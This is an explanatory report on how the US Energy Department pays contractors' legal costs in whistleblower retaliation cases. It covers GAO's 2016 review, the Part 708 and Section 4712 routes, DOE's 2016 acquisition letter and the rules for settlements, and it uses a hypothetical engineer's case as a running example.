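# How the US Energy Department Pays Contractors' Legal Costs in Whistleblower Retaliation Cases

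## How contractor-run Energy Department sites are paid and how retaliation claims arise

The US Department of Energy (DOE) owns nuclear weapons plants, cleanup sites and research laboratories, but private companies and universities run nearly all of them under contract. DOE repays most of what these contractors spend. When an employee accuses a contractor of punishing her for reporting a hazard or fraud, the contractor can generally charge its defense lawyers' fees to DOE. The employee finds her own lawyer or argues the case alone.

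The practice grew out of the way DOE hires contractors. During the Second World War, the government needed companies to help build an atomic bomb but could not define the scope, cost or schedule in advance. It therefore hired contractors to run its plants and paid what the work cost instead of a fixed price. DOE still uses this kind of agreement, called a management and operating contract, under which a company or university runs a government-owned site or laboratory. So does the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the semi-autonomous agency within DOE that looks after nuclear weapons.

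### Owner, operator and regulator

At Hanford, in Washington State, DOE owns the land, the buildings and the underground tanks of radioactive waste, and several companies share the cleanup under separate contracts. The Savannah River Site in South Carolina combines cleanup with weapons work, also with more than one contractor. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California designs nuclear weapons, and its scientists work for the contractor that operates it, not for the government. Universities hold some DOE contracts directly. The Department of Energy's *Calendar Year 2026* (2026), a list of reports by DOE's internal watchdog, the Inspector General, includes an audit of costs that the Regents of the University of California claimed under one such contract.

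DOE spends more than 90 percent of its annual budget on contracts, according to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Management Challenges at the Department of Energy* (2025). In fiscal 2023, DOE obligated (legally committed) $46.3 billion to contracts, including about $36.7 billion to management and operating contracts, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO, 2024), which audits federal agencies for Congress. DOE had 24 management and operating contracts that year, and the contractors' actual costs came to more than $30 billion, according to GAO's *Inspector General's Budget Estimates for Audits of Certain Contractors' Costs Need Improvement* (2025). In fiscal 2019, those costs were $17.3 billion under 23 contracts. GAO was still using the fiscal 2023 total in July 2025, and the current total is probably higher if the trend has continued.

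Those figures leave out a good deal of nuclear cleanup. Since fiscal 2020, DOE's cleanup office has used a different model, in which a contractor receives task orders, each for a stated result. By the end of March 2025, the office had awarded 57 task orders under nine such contracts, according to GAO's *Nuclear Waste Cleanup* (2026). Much of the work at Hanford is done under this model. The difference between the models matters less for legal costs than it might seem. DOE told GAO that any contract with a cost-reimbursement element generally lets the contractor recover reasonable legal costs, according to *Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening* (2016).

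DOE also regulates safety at its own sites. At a commercial nuclear power plant, a utility runs the reactor and pays its own lawyers, while a separate federal agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, writes the safety rules and fines the utility for violations. The commission generally has no authority over DOE facilities. Congress authorized DOE to set nuclear safety standards for its own sites and to penalize contractors that violate them. DOE's Office of Enforcement enforces these standards, but the NNSA administrator makes the enforcement decisions for NNSA's contractors. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an outside body, advises the Secretary of Energy but cannot issue safety rules or compel DOE to follow its advice.

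DOE wants its waste plants finished on time, but it is also the agency that would fine a builder for punishing an engineer who slowed the job down. GAO described this double role as unusual among operators of nuclear facilities. DOE controls the money and has staff on the site every day, so it is in a strong position to insist on good behavior, and the double role need not lead to lax enforcement. But an official who uses that position against a contractor also disrupts a project for which DOE has to answer to Congress.

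### How the money moves

DOE pays this kind of contractor in two ways. It reimburses the contractor's actual costs, such as wages, materials, subcontractors and lawyers, instead of paying a fixed price. It also pays a fee, which is the contractor's profit and depends partly on performance. The *Public Contracts* title of the U.S. Code, which covers federal purchases from private firms, requires civilian agencies to link award fees in new contracts to cost, schedule and performance, and it forbids any award fee for work below a satisfactory standard. Retaliation is not one of those measures, so under that statute it could affect the fee only as a matter of performance.

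Under a management and operating contract, DOE gives the contractor a letter of credit, which lets it draw cash directly from federal accounts to cover its spending without first submitting an invoice. GAO noted in 2025 that DOE does not review these costs before the money leaves, so they are checked afterwards, mainly through audits. As a result, the government has often already paid a law firm by the time an official asks whether it should have covered the fees.

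That official is the contracting officer, the federal employee who administers the contract. Contracting officers direct the contractor's performance at a site and decide which costs are allowable, meaning that the law, the regulations and the contract permit the government to pay them. The Inspector General's auditors can advise, but the contracting officer decides. When a contracting officer disallows a cost, the contractor must pay it, and DOE may have to negotiate to recover the money, generally within a six-year limit. DOE lost more than 3,500 of its 15,705 federal employees in 2025, according to its Office of Inspector General, which gave no separate figure for contracting staff, so it is unclear how many contracting officers left.

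Retaliation can affect a contractor's finances through reimbursement of legal costs, civil penalties and the contractor's fee. The contracting officer decides on reimbursement. The Office of Enforcement or the NNSA administrator can issue a notice of violation, a formal finding that the contractor broke a safety rule, and can attach a civil penalty to it. Officials who judge the contractor's performance can reduce its fee. Reimbursement lowers the contractor's cost of fighting an employee's claim, while a penalty or smaller fee would increase the cost of having retaliated. A ruling that the contractor retaliated does not automatically lead to a penalty or a fee cut, because DOE officials must decide to pursue each one.

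### What the law protects

A protected disclosure is a report for which the law forbids an employer to punish the person who made it. DOE has its own definition in Part 708 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which appears online as the eCFR's *DOE Contractor Employee Protection Program*. The employee must reasonably believe that the information reveals one of the following:

- a breach of a law or regulation, if the breach is substantial;
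- a danger to the health or safety of workers or the public, if it is "substantial and specific";
- fraud, abuse of authority, or gross mismanagement or waste of money.

She must also report her concern to a DOE official, a member of Congress, another government official who oversees the site, her employer, or a contractor higher up the contracting chain. An engineer who turns out to be wrong about a valve, for example, is still protected if her belief was reasonable.

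Part 708 also protects employees who take part in congressional proceedings or refuse dangerous or illegal work. Before refusing, employees must ask the employer to fix the problem, and they must report the problem to an appropriate official or to the employer within 30 days. An employee who improperly reveals classified information while raising a concern cannot use Part 708, which is a serious limit at a weapons laboratory.

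Retaliation is a negative employment action, from intimidation to demotion or dismissal, that the contractor would not have taken without the protected conduct. Because motive is hard to prove, Part 708 divides the burden of proof. The employee must show that her disclosure more likely than not contributed to the contractor's action. The contractor must then prove by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard, that it would have taken the same action anyway. Meeting that standard takes witnesses, personnel files and a lot of lawyers' time.

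### Four routes for a claim

A retaliation claim can take any of four routes.

- **Part 708.** The employee files with DOE, usually at the field office for her site, within 90 days. Unless that office dismisses the claim, DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals investigates it and one of its administrative judges hears it.
- **The Energy Reorganization Act.** This law protects workers who raise nuclear safety concerns, and claims under it go to the Labor Department, which also holds hearings. If a year passes without a ruling, the employee can generally sue in federal court.
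- **Section 4712.** The employee has three years to complain to the Inspector General, who investigates without a formal hearing and reports to the Secretary of Energy for a decision. An employee who loses, or who has no order after 210 days, can take the contractor before a federal jury.
- **Federal or state court.** In some circumstances the employee can sue the contractor directly, under laws that differ from state to state.

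An employee who pursues the same facts under another law generally gives up her Part 708 claim, though she can return to it if the Inspector General makes an initial inquiry and decides not to continue. Section 4712 requires a violation of law related to a federal contract or grant, but the violation need not be "substantial." It covers employees of DOE grant recipients as well as contractors' employees. Congress enacted it in 2013 as a four-year pilot and made it permanent in December 2016. Under the U.S. Code, no agreement or condition of employment can waive the rights it gives.

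Part 708 is the least secure of the four because DOE created it by regulation and can repeal it the same way. DOE issued it in 1992 and in 2019 revised it for the first time in twenty years. In May 2026, the Department of Energy's *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026) set out a rule under which Part 708 would expire after one year unless DOE extended it. The same would apply to Part 719, which governs how contractors manage their legal costs. DOE exempted its main nuclear safety rules, reasoning that they support the federal scheme that protects contractors against liability for nuclear accidents, and that any doubt about that protection could make it harder to hire contractors.

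DOE withdrew the rule on July 9, 2026 after adverse comments, but an identical proposal was still pending (law firm Foley & Lardner, *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating*, 2026). Part 708 stayed in force. If it lapsed, an employee could still use the other three routes but would lose the one that offers a hearing inside DOE.

### One claim, two sets of lawyers

Ruth Keller, a hypothetical engineer, works for a company that runs a DOE waste site under a cost-reimbursement contract. In March she finds that a crew has signed off on ventilation tests that nobody ran. She tells her supervisor, who does nothing, and then a DOE safety official at the site. Both reports count as protected disclosures, since Part 708 also covers reports to the employer.

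On June 1 the company dismisses Keller, citing a reorganization. She consults an employment lawyer at her own expense. The lawyer may offer to take the case for a share of whatever she recovers, which would spare her savings but give the lawyer part of any back pay. Meanwhile, the company's in-house counsel reviews the dismissal, and the company can normally charge counsel's salary to the contract.

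Keller has until August 30 to file under Part 708, and she files on July 10. Part 708 offers her no confidentiality, so the company receives her name with the complaint. It has 15 days to respond and retains an outside law firm. DOE officials told GAO that in most cases the department grants provisional reimbursement, which covers the contractor's legal costs while the case is pending. The contractor must repay those costs if they later prove unallowable. Public money may therefore be paying for the company's defense from early in the case.

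The timetable in Part 708 indicates how long both sides will need lawyers. The field office has 15 days to send the complaint to the company, the company has 15 days to respond, and the field office has another 25 to pass the case to the Office of Hearings and Appeals. The investigator then has 60 days, the judge must hold the hearing within 90 days of the investigator's report, and the decision is due 60 days after the judge receives the transcript. That adds up to 265 days, or nearly nine months, if the transcript arrives immediately and nobody extends a deadline. An appeal can add about 110 days.

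During those months, the lawyers may question witnesses under oath, dispute documents and prepare for cross-examination. Keller's legal bill grows with the hours, unless her lawyer is working for a share of any award. The company's bill grows too, but DOE is paying it. DOE also pays the investigator and the judge, so Keller's side may be the only one at the hearing without federal funding.

If Keller wins, the judge may, but need not, order the company under Part 708 to reinstate her, pay her lost wages and cover her reasonable legal costs. Federal law also generally bars DOE from reimbursing legal costs that the company incurs after an adverse determination, a ruling on the merits that it retaliated. If she loses, she gets nothing toward her lawyer's bill, and the company keeps its reimbursement as long as the contracting officer accepts the costs as allowable.

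The company may prefer to settle before the hearing. It pays Keller an agreed sum, her lawyer takes a share, and no judge rules on whether the company retaliated. The company can then ask DOE to cover the settlement as well as the legal fees.

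## What the Government Accountability Office found in 2016

GAO examined cases like Keller's in *Whistleblower Protections Need Strengthening*, published in July 2016. It reported that DOE generally paid for contractors' lawyers, and that most of the employees in a small sample appeared to have no lawyer. GAO did not calculate what the contractors' lawyers cost or recommend changing how DOE pays for them.

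### The request and the method

Three Democratic senators, Claire McCaskill of Missouri, Edward Markey of Massachusetts and Ron Wyden of Oregon, asked for the review in March 2014, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senators decry Energy Department 'war on whistleblowers'*. The Secretary of Energy had announced "zero tolerance" for retaliation in the 1990s, but a House subcommittee was still hearing of new cases in May 2000. In 2011 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board reported a "failed safety culture" at the waste treatment plant under construction at Hanford, where a former manager said he had lost his position for raising safety problems.

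GAO asked how DOE had evaluated whether contractor employees felt free to raise concerns, and what it had learned. It also asked what limited the channels for raising concerns or seeking protection, and how far DOE held contractors accountable for retaliation and for chilled work environments, where employees fear retaliation too much to raise concerns. None of these questions was about money, and legal costs came up only as one of the obstacles facing an employee with a claim.

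GAO's main evidence on those obstacles was 87 Part 708 case files from ten sites, covering fiscal 2009 to 2014. It chose the ten sites with the largest budgets among those with at least one Part 708 claim. DOE had complete claim data for only two of those years, so a large site whose claims all fell in other years could have been left out. GAO also visited Hanford, Savannah River and Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where it interviewed staff from ten contractors as well as DOE lawyers and contracting officers.

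GAO warned that the case files do not represent all DOE sites. The files also leave out employees who took their claims to the Labor Department or to court. Those employees may have been more likely to have lawyers, since few people sue a large company without one.

GAO's interviews were also limited by the presence of an outside lawyer, whom one contractor brought to every meeting, including the one with the manager who handled employees' concerns. The lawyer advised his client not to answer some questions and answered others himself. GAO did not say who was paying the lawyer.

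### Who had a lawyer, and who paid

GAO found that contractors' attorney fees and settlement costs are "generally reimbursable," while employees may have to pay for their own lawyers. It relied on what DOE officials said about their contracts and practice, and did not examine law firms' invoices. Officials said they paid provisionally in "most cases," but GAO did not give a percentage.

DOE told GAO that it makes the final decision on whether the costs are allowable only after the last appeal or a settlement. In a case like Keller's, that could be more than a year after she filed.

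GAO randomly selected 30 cases with complete files to see which parties had lawyers. The employee did not appear to have hired a lawyer in 22 of the cases, while a lawyer submitted the contractor's response in 26. GAO cautioned that these results do not generalize beyond the sample.

GAO judged whether a party had a lawyer mostly by who had prepared the complaint, the response and the supporting documents, so it could have missed an employee who hired one later, for the hearing. It also counted contractors' in-house lawyers together with outside firms. Outside firms bill for each case, but in-house lawyers draw their salaries anyway, so we cannot tell from the 26 cases how often a claim led to extra spending.

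All ten contractors told GAO that they employed lawyers to manage Part 708 claims. At one site, a contractor brought its general counsel to informal mediation meetings before the employee had entered the Part 708 process. The DOE official who ran the site's employee concerns program, an office where workers can raise problems outside their chain of command, thought this might intimidate employees.

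GAO described two cases in which employees seemed to have struggled with the procedure. An investigator dismissed one complaint because it was too vague to describe a protected disclosure. The employee supplied more detail on appeal, but she lost because the investigator thought the new account did not match her earlier testimony. In the other case, an employee alleged that a contractor had allowed changes to classified nuclear weapons drawings without an approved change notice. The Office of Hearings and Appeals dismissed his appeal, finding that his allegations did not support a plausible claim. The Inspector General later confirmed his allegation about the drawings.

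A good lawyer might have won both claims, but these cases don't show how much lawyers matter. GAO did not compare the results of employees with and without lawyers. That comparison would be hard to interpret anyway, because lawyers tend to turn down weak claims. The Office of Hearings and Appeals also fairly pointed out in its defense that its judges are neutral and cannot bend the case law to help one side.

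It is also unclear why so many employees went without a lawyer. A DOE official told GAO that most lawyers take whistleblower cases for a share of the recovery, a claim GAO did not try to verify. If the official was right, upfront legal fees cannot be the whole explanation. Lawyers who work for a share need to expect a recovery, and Part 708 did not guarantee that even an employee who won would be paid. In 1998, a federal court dismissed the suit of an employee who had won a $300,000 retaliation award and wanted DOE to enforce it. The court held that DOE had no duty to do so and called the rule "a mere milquetoast of a regulation." DOE revised Part 708 the following year, but GAO found in 2016 that employees still could not compel DOE to enforce an order.

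### What GAO left unmeasured

GAO did not report contractors' total legal costs in retaliation cases, the average cost per case, or how often DOE later refused costs that it had paid provisionally. It tried to find out how many cases contractors had settled at the three sites it visited, but it could not verify that the information was complete or accurate. DOE did not track settlements. The Inspector General had given a dollar figure for a few of them that February, but no one had a figure for the whole department.

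GAO's evidence therefore supports the claim that DOE usually paid, but includes little about how much. This is a serious gap for judging whether reimbursement encourages contractors to fight claims, because a contractor that spends $20,000 of public money on a claim is in a very different position from one that spends $2 million.

None of GAO's six recommendations concerned reimbursement. GAO did not explain why, but the senators had asked about DOE's culture, and GAO had described the payments as generally allowed under the contracts. So, on the evidence it collected, it had no breach of the rules to correct.

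The senators wanted to go further. McCaskill had pressed DOE to explain why it reimbursed contractors' legal fees, which she believed encouraged drawn-out litigation, according to the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee. In September 2016, the three introduced a bill that Wyden said would stop taxpayers from "picking up the tab" for those costs (Office of Senator Wyden, 2016). Markey accused DOE of reimbursing contractors "indiscriminately," even though the law limits such payments. His accusation goes beyond GAO's findings, because the rules allow provisional payment and GAO did not test how carefully officials made the final decisions.

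### How far the Section 4712 pilot had reached

GAO's other finding relevant to costs concerned Section 4712, which was still a pilot. McCaskill had written it to be permanent, but House lawmakers made it temporary, according to the Center for Public Integrity's *Nuclear weapons contractors repeatedly stifle whistleblowers, auditors say* (2016).

GAO wrote that DOE can generally reimburse a settlement to the same extent as other legal costs. Under the pilot, it could do so only if the contracting officer, together with a legal adviser, determined that there was "very little likelihood" that the employee would have won. By GAO's account, Keller's employer would have to pay for settling a strong Section 4712 claim itself, but it could ask DOE to cover the settlement if she had brought the same claim under Part 708.

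The pilot also gave employees stronger protections than Part 708 did. GAO found several cases in which Part 708's 90-day deadline had contributed to the dismissal of a complaint, and in at least one of them the employee would have been within the pilot's three-year limit. If DOE found retaliation under the pilot, it had to order a remedy, and the employee could go to court to enforce it.

The pilot did not help employees whose employer's contract did not include it. Congress had told DOE to make its "best efforts" to add the necessary clause whenever it made a major modification to a contract, but had not defined "best efforts" or "major modification." DOE sent its contracting officers a notice about the pilot in October 2013 and followed up later. In August 2015, DOE officials told GAO that they did not know which contracts included the pilot.

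In April 2016, DOE produced a list showing that it had added the pilot to 19 of its 22 management and operating contracts. DOE left at least 19 other prime contracts off the list, so it could account for only 22 of at least 41. It also could not say when it had modified any of them.

GAO found that four of the ten contractors it had interviewed had adopted the pilot, two in 2014 and two in 2015. The other six were all five of the interviewed contractors at Hanford, where the board had criticized the safety culture in 2011, and the contractor that ran the liquid radioactive waste facility at Savannah River. Together, these six employed more than 8,000 people. The two sets of figures do not necessarily conflict, because the Hanford contracts were probably among those missing from DOE's list.

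DOE officials said that some contracts were close to expiring, that some contractors had complained of outsized cost or effort, and that the work was continuing. Those reasons may explain a few cases, but GAO found that DOE had modified five of the six contracts for other purposes since 2013 without adding the pilot. Officials acknowledged three "major" modifications to at least one of them.

By May 2016, more than three years after Congress created the pilot, only one employee had filed a claim under it at DOE, and the Inspector General was still investigating. The tighter rule on settlements had therefore probably not changed any payments. Officials told GAO that Part 708 was already robust and that the pilot added little. GAO replied that DOE could not know this because no one had yet decided a case under the pilot.

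Officials in the Inspector General's office had said that employees would not need a lawyer, because investigators would spend enough time with them to identify the disclosure and the retaliation. GAO thought that some employees without lawyers might therefore do better under the pilot. That is plausible, but the same lack of cases weakens the argument, and the contractor could still have its own lawyers answer the investigators.

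### DOE's response and the six recommendations

DOE agreed with five of the six recommendations. Glenn Podonsky, its top official for safety and security oversight, wrote that the department "acknowledges that work remains," as the Center for Public Integrity reported.

DOE rejected the recommendation to evaluate the pilot, saying it had no authority to evaluate its own Inspector General's work. GAO replied that DOE, not the Inspector General, was responsible for adding the pilot to contracts, which seems right. DOE did offer to compare the pilot with Part 708 before making any changes to Part 708.

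In its statement on the report, the watchdog group Hanford Challenge (2016) doubted that any of this would work, saying past reforms that relied on DOE to reform itself had "quickly ended up in the garbage bin." It wanted Congress to add punitive damages and let employees take their claims directly to a federal jury.

By May 2026, GAO had closed four of its six recommendations as implemented and one as not implemented, and it still listed one as partially addressed, according to its web page for the report.

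| What GAO recommended | DOE's response in 2016 | GAO's status, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Have an independent party measure employees' willingness to raise concerns | Agreed | Open, partially addressed |
| Protect the independence of employee concerns programs | Agreed | Closed, implemented |
| Evaluate the Section 4712 pilot | Disagreed | Closed, not implemented |
| State in regulation that retaliation over nuclear safety is a safety violation | Agreed | Closed, implemented |
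| Routinely collect information on proven retaliation and act on it | Agreed, but considered it done | Closed, implemented |
| Define evidence of a chilled work environment and the steps to take against contractors | Agreed | Closed, implemented |

DOE did not carry out the recommendation most closely related to legal costs. In March 2021, it reported that its Office of Hearings and Appeals had reviewed the Part 708 program and covered three of the four points GAO had asked about. The review did not cover which contractors had not adopted the pilot, or why. GAO closed the recommendation, noting that the pilot had expired and that DOE planned no further work. By then Congress had made Section 4712 permanent, so it no longer needed the evaluation to decide whether to extend the pilot. But DOE never fully explained to GAO why the pilot had not covered thousands of employees.

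Two of the closed recommendations led to changes in enforcement. DOE amended its nuclear safety rules, effective January 2017, to make clear that it can fine contractors for retaliation over nuclear safety. According to GAO, DOE's Office of Enforcement must now review Labor Department complaints and court decisions every quarter. In 2016, DOE said it had been receiving this information from the Labor Department since 2014, but it could show GAO only the information for the first two quarters of fiscal 2016.

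The other two closures are less convincing. In April 2024, Senator Charles Grassley (2024) complained to the Secretary of Energy that three recommendations were still open after nearly eight years. He quoted GAO's view at the time that DOE's 2019 order on employee concerns programs did not fully address the programs' independence. DOE then gave GAO more information, including an internal checklist for staff reviewing whether a contractor's program is independent of management, human resources and the legal office. According to the Department of Energy's *GAO-IG Act Required Reporting* (2025), GAO still counted the recommendation as open on September 30, 2024. GAO closed it within the following year. The checklist is a safeguard if staff use it, but DOE still does not dictate where in its organization a contractor puts the program.

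GAO's reversal on chilled work environments is more puzzling. DOE revised its safety management policy in January 2018. In June 2024, GAO told the Secretary in *Priority Open Recommendations* (2024) that the revised policy "does not define the appropriate steps" for holding contractors accountable. GAO still counted the recommendation as open on October 1, 2025, according to the next edition of DOE's *GAO-IG Act Required Reporting*, although DOE had considered it finished since November 2017.

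By May 2026, GAO had closed the recommendation as implemented, citing the same 2018 revision. GAO now wrote that the policy "does broadly define the appropriate steps," including the use of safety regulations, contract clauses and enforcement tools. But in 2016 GAO had noted that DOE's policy already provided for holding contractors accountable through those same means, and had found it too vague. GAO also did not point to any new definition of what counts as evidence of a chilled work environment, which was half of what it had recommended. It may have decided that a general policy was good enough. The closure is weak evidence that DOE does anything differently.

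GAO's remaining open recommendation is for an independent measure of whether employees feel able to speak up. DOE's assessors did 11 safety-related assessments in fiscal 2025 and have finished a multi-year review of the surveys that sites use to judge their own safety culture. They planned to publish the lessons in 2026. GAO called this work substantial progress and said it might satisfy the recommendation once complete. But GAO originally wanted an independent party to ask employees, and reviewing how well contractors survey their own employees falls short of that.

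Worker protection has also become less prominent in GAO's dealings with DOE. *Priority Open Recommendations* (2025), published in April, listed it among GAO's priority areas. In July 2026, GAO asked the Secretary to focus on three areas: nuclear modernization, environmental liabilities, and energy security and programs (*Priority Open Recommendations*, 2026).

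## Which legal costs the government pays, from first invoice to final decision

DOE tightened its instructions on paying contractors' lawyers within weeks of GAO's report, although GAO had not asked it to change how it pays them. On August 4, 2016, it issued Acquisition Letter 2016-06, *Provisional Reimbursement and Allowability of Costs Associated with Whistleblower Actions*. The letter sets out when DOE and NNSA contracting officers may pay for a whistleblower case and when they must refuse.

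The letter applies two regulations, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which governs purchasing across the government, and the Department of Energy Acquisition Regulation (DEAR), which adds DOE's own rules. How much a contractor recovers depends largely on which law the employee used. The FAR sets strict terms for Section 4712 claims. DEAR 931.205-47(h) covers most other retaliation claims, including Part 708 claims, Labor Department complaints and lawsuits in federal or state court. The contracting officer has much more discretion in these cases.

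### The first invoices

A contractor can ask DOE to pay its lawyers before anyone has ruled on the claim. The Department of Energy's *Costs related to legal and other proceedings*, a DEAR provision, lets a contracting officer provisionally pay the costs of an ordinary claim "in appropriate cases," but does not define such cases. The provision applies to contractors and subcontractors with contracts over $5 million. DOE's earlier guidance, *Costs Associated with Whistleblower Actions* (2014), allowed contracting officers to consult DOE's lawyers about provisional payment but did not require it.

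Under the 2016 letter, the contractor must also justify its request in writing, thoroughly explaining the facts behind the claim and how it will control its legal costs. The letter also requires the contracting officer to weigh any history the contractor has of violating the rules against retaliation, and DOE's site lawyers should consult a designated contact in the General Counsel's office at headquarters before giving advice. In Ruth Keller's case, the company would have to explain her dismissal to DOE before DOE paid the law firm's first bill. But DOE would have only the company's account, because the letter does not require anyone to ask Keller for hers at this stage.

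DOE can provisionally approve legal costs before a lawsuit is filed, as it did in a 2010 dispute at Hanford. Bechtel National, which was building the waste treatment plant there, warned DOE in September that a former employee might sue for discrimination. On October 7, DOE authorized the company "to provisionally charge outside and in-house costs to the contract," according to the Court of Federal Claims' *Bechtel National, Inc. v. USA* (2018). DOE added that it might disallow the costs later. The employee filed her lawsuit on December 22, more than two months after the authorization.

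For Section 4712 claims, by contrast, contracting officers generally withhold payment while the claim is pending, under the codified FAR's *Costs related to legal and other proceedings* (2026). They may pay earlier if that serves the government's interests, but the contractor must provide security or other adequate assurance and agree to repay any unallowable costs with interest. The DEAR provision has no equivalent requirement for ordinary claims.

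DOE's 2016 letter relaxed the FAR terms slightly by letting a contracting officer accept a good record of handling overpayments as adequate assurance. A large site contractor with orderly accounts might therefore post no security. It would still need the contracting officer to make an exception to receive provisional payment, whereas at the time of GAO's report, DOE usually paid legal costs provisionally for ordinary claims.

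If a contracting officer provisionally disallows the costs of an ordinary claim, the contractor cannot pay for the defense, a settlement or an award with money that DOE has advanced. Without this rule, a contractor that draws cash through a letter of credit could keep paying its lawyers from federal funds while it argued with DOE over whether the costs were allowable.

### Keeping the bills apart

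Contractors must keep the legal costs of each whistleblower case, including the time of their own lawyers, separate from their other costs. Otherwise, the salary of the in-house lawyer who handled Keller's dismissal would be mixed into the company's general overhead, and no contracting officer could later disallow it. The FAR defines costs more broadly for Section 4712 claims, to include consultants, clerical work and the time of employees, officers and directors, from before the proceeding begins until after it ends.

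Every large contractor should therefore be able to work out what a particular claim has cost. GAO had no department-wide total in 2016, but the contractors' accounts should have contained the figures needed to calculate one.

Part 719, the Department of Energy (DOE) regulation on contractors' legal costs, covers all management and operating contracts and most other cost-reimbursement contracts over $100 million. *Contractor Legal Management Requirements; Acquisition Regulations* (2013) revised it. The contractor needs an engagement letter once it expects an outside firm to provide $25,000 or more in services on a lawsuit. It must also give DOE a staffing and resource plan for a "significant matter," which generally means one expected to cost more than $100,000. One commenter wanted to raise that threshold to $250,000. DOE refused, saying the lower figure had helped it find and eliminate duplicative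 work by outside lawyers.

In the 2016 letter, DOE decided to treat every whistleblower claim as a significant matter, whatever its expected cost. A contractor now has to plan its defense of a $20,000 claim as it would a much larger one, and DOE's site lawyers have to consult the General Counsel about it. This may be the letter's most practical change, because DOE can see the planned spending in advance.

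The legal basis for the change is a little uncertain. In one reply to the 2013 comments, DOE described a significant matter as one that its lawyers designate in writing and that will cost more than $100,000. In another, it treated either condition as enough. If a matter must meet both, an acquisition letter alone could not drop the dollar threshold.

Part 719 also creates an awkward relationship between DOE and the contractor. DOE maintains that they share a legal interest in defending the claim, mainly because it reimburses the allowable costs. Under that theory, a contractor can send DOE its lawyers' confidential analysis without losing the privilege that keeps the analysis from the employee. One commenter pointed out that DOE's and the contractor's interests may later diverge, for example if the government takes action against the contractor, but DOE answered that contractors may not withhold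 required documents for that reason. So in Keller's case, DOE might receive the company's private assessment of her claim on the theory that they share an interest, then use it to decide whether the company broke the rules.

### When the contractor loses

Congress dealt with lost cases in section 627 of the Energy Policy Act of 2005, now 42 U.S.C. 5853. The Department of Labor's *Excerpts from Conference Report 109-190* reproduces the text as passed, and FindLaw's *Limitation on legal fee reimbursement* (2024) has it as codified. DOE may not reimburse a contractor or subcontractor for legal fees or expenses on a complaint that it incurs after any of these events:

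- the Director of DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals rules against it on the merits of a Part 708 claim;
- a Labor Department administrative law judge rules against it on the merits of an Energy Reorganization Act claim;
- a state or federal court enters a final judgment against it for retaliating over disclosures that the Energy Reorganization Act, the federal civil service whistleblower law or a comparable state law protects.

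The bar ends if a later review reverses the ruling. It also does not apply to payments DOE owes under a contract made before August 8, 2005.

Because of the word "after," the statute does not bar payment of what the contractor spent before the ruling, and the lawyers have usually done most of their work by then. Under Part 708, an administrative judge hears the claim and issues the first decision, but the statute names only the Director, who decides appeals. DOE reads it the same way in a footnote to the 2016 letter. If Keller's company lost before the judge and appealed, the statute would not stop DOE from paying for the appeal. For a claim at the Labor Department, the bar would begin with the judge's decision.

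For costs incurred before the ruling, contracting officers apply the DEAR provision instead. They decide case by case, considering the contract, the cost rules, the facts and federal policy against retaliation. Approving those costs after DOE's own hearings office had found retaliation would be odd, but neither the statute nor the letter expressly forbids it.

The FAR goes further for Section 4712 claims. If the Secretary of Energy orders the contractor to take corrective action, all of the contractor's costs in the proceeding become unallowable, including those incurred before the order. The provision's coverage is less clear when the Secretary rejects a claim and the employee then wins in court. It refers to an agency head's order or a monetary penalty, and it excludes compensatory damages from the meaning of "penalty," so a contractor could argue that it doesn't cover a jury verdict for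 back pay and damages. DOE would have other grounds for refusing to reimburse the costs, including the breach-of-contract reasoning that courts developed in discrimination cases.

A reversal reopens the question of payment under both sets of rules, but it does not entitle the contractor to reimbursement. The contracting officer should read both decisions to see why the contractor won. If an appeals court threw out the case because the employee filed too late, for example, that has no bearing on whether the company retaliated, so the contracting officer may give some weight to the original finding.

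### The Hanford contract and the 2005 exception

DOE awarded Bechtel the Hanford treatment plant contract on December 11, 2000, so the exception for older contracts covered it. In its 2014 guidance, DOE applied the statutory bar to management and operating contracts that it had extended without competition after the cutoff. The Hanford contract was for designing, building and commissioning a plant and appears to fall outside that category. So the 2005 law alone probably did not prevent DOE from paying Bechtel's legal fees after a ruling against the company.

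But the exception preserves only payments that the old contract required. Bechtel's contract excluded legal costs that were unallowable by law or under its other terms, and liabilities that Bechtel's managers caused through willful misconduct, lack of good faith or failure to exercise prudent business judgment. A contracting officer could have refused payment on any of those grounds. The exclusion of costs unallowable by law is somewhat circular, because the contract defers to the law and the law defers to the contract. Neither court that heard Bechtel's later dispute with DOE had to resolve that problem, because both of the underlying lawsuits had settled.

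### When the parties settle

When a case settles, the contracting officer has no ruling to rely on, so someone at DOE has to judge the claim. Before August 2016, the DEAR provision listed what contracting officers should consider in an ordinary case but set no threshold. Under the August 2016 letter, DOE may not pay the costs of the case if the contractor "more likely than not" violated the law or policy against retaliation.

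This narrows the gap that GAO described a month earlier between Part 708 and the Section 4712 pilot. If Keller settled a Part 708 claim and the evidence showed that the company had probably dismissed her for reporting the missing ventilation tests, the contracting officer would now have to refuse payment.

When a contractor settles a Section 4712 claim, DOE can pay the contractor's legal costs only if the employee had "very little likelihood" of winning, as under the pilot. Even then, DOE can pay no more than 80 percent of those costs.

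The two tests differ most for claims that are neither clearly strong nor clearly weak. Suppose a contracting officer thinks there is one chance in three that the company retaliated. If Keller had filed under Part 708, DOE could pay all reasonable settlement and legal costs. If she had filed under Section 4712, DOE should pay nothing, because one chance in three is more than "very little."

In a Part 708 hearing, the contractor must meet the "clear and convincing" standard, so it can lose even if its explanation is probably true. If the contracting officer asks only whether the company more likely than not retaliated, the same contractor could settle and be reimbursed for a case it would have lost at a hearing. The letter contains no instruction for contracting officers to apply the hearing's heavier burden. The Section 4712 test has less of this problem because it concerns the employee's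 chance of success.

Even so, DOE interpreted the Section 4712 test in a way that helps contractors. In the letter, it noted that a company may sensibly settle a claim that is probably false because a jury might still find for the employee. Under DOE's interpretation, contracting officers should ignore that risk and look at the facts, whereas a literal reading of "likelihood of success" would count the chance of a sympathetic jury against the contractor.

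Under both tests, the contractor must describe all the claims and hand over the filings and the settlement agreement. For a Section 4712 claim, it must also explain in writing why the employee was unlikely to win. If the contractor responds slowly or incompletely, the contracting officer may refuse payment for that reason alone. For ordinary claims, the contracting officer should also consider what the employee submitted in the case and how the contractor has dealt with whistleblowers in the past. DOE cautioned that this review should not turn into a "full-dress litigation" of the claim.

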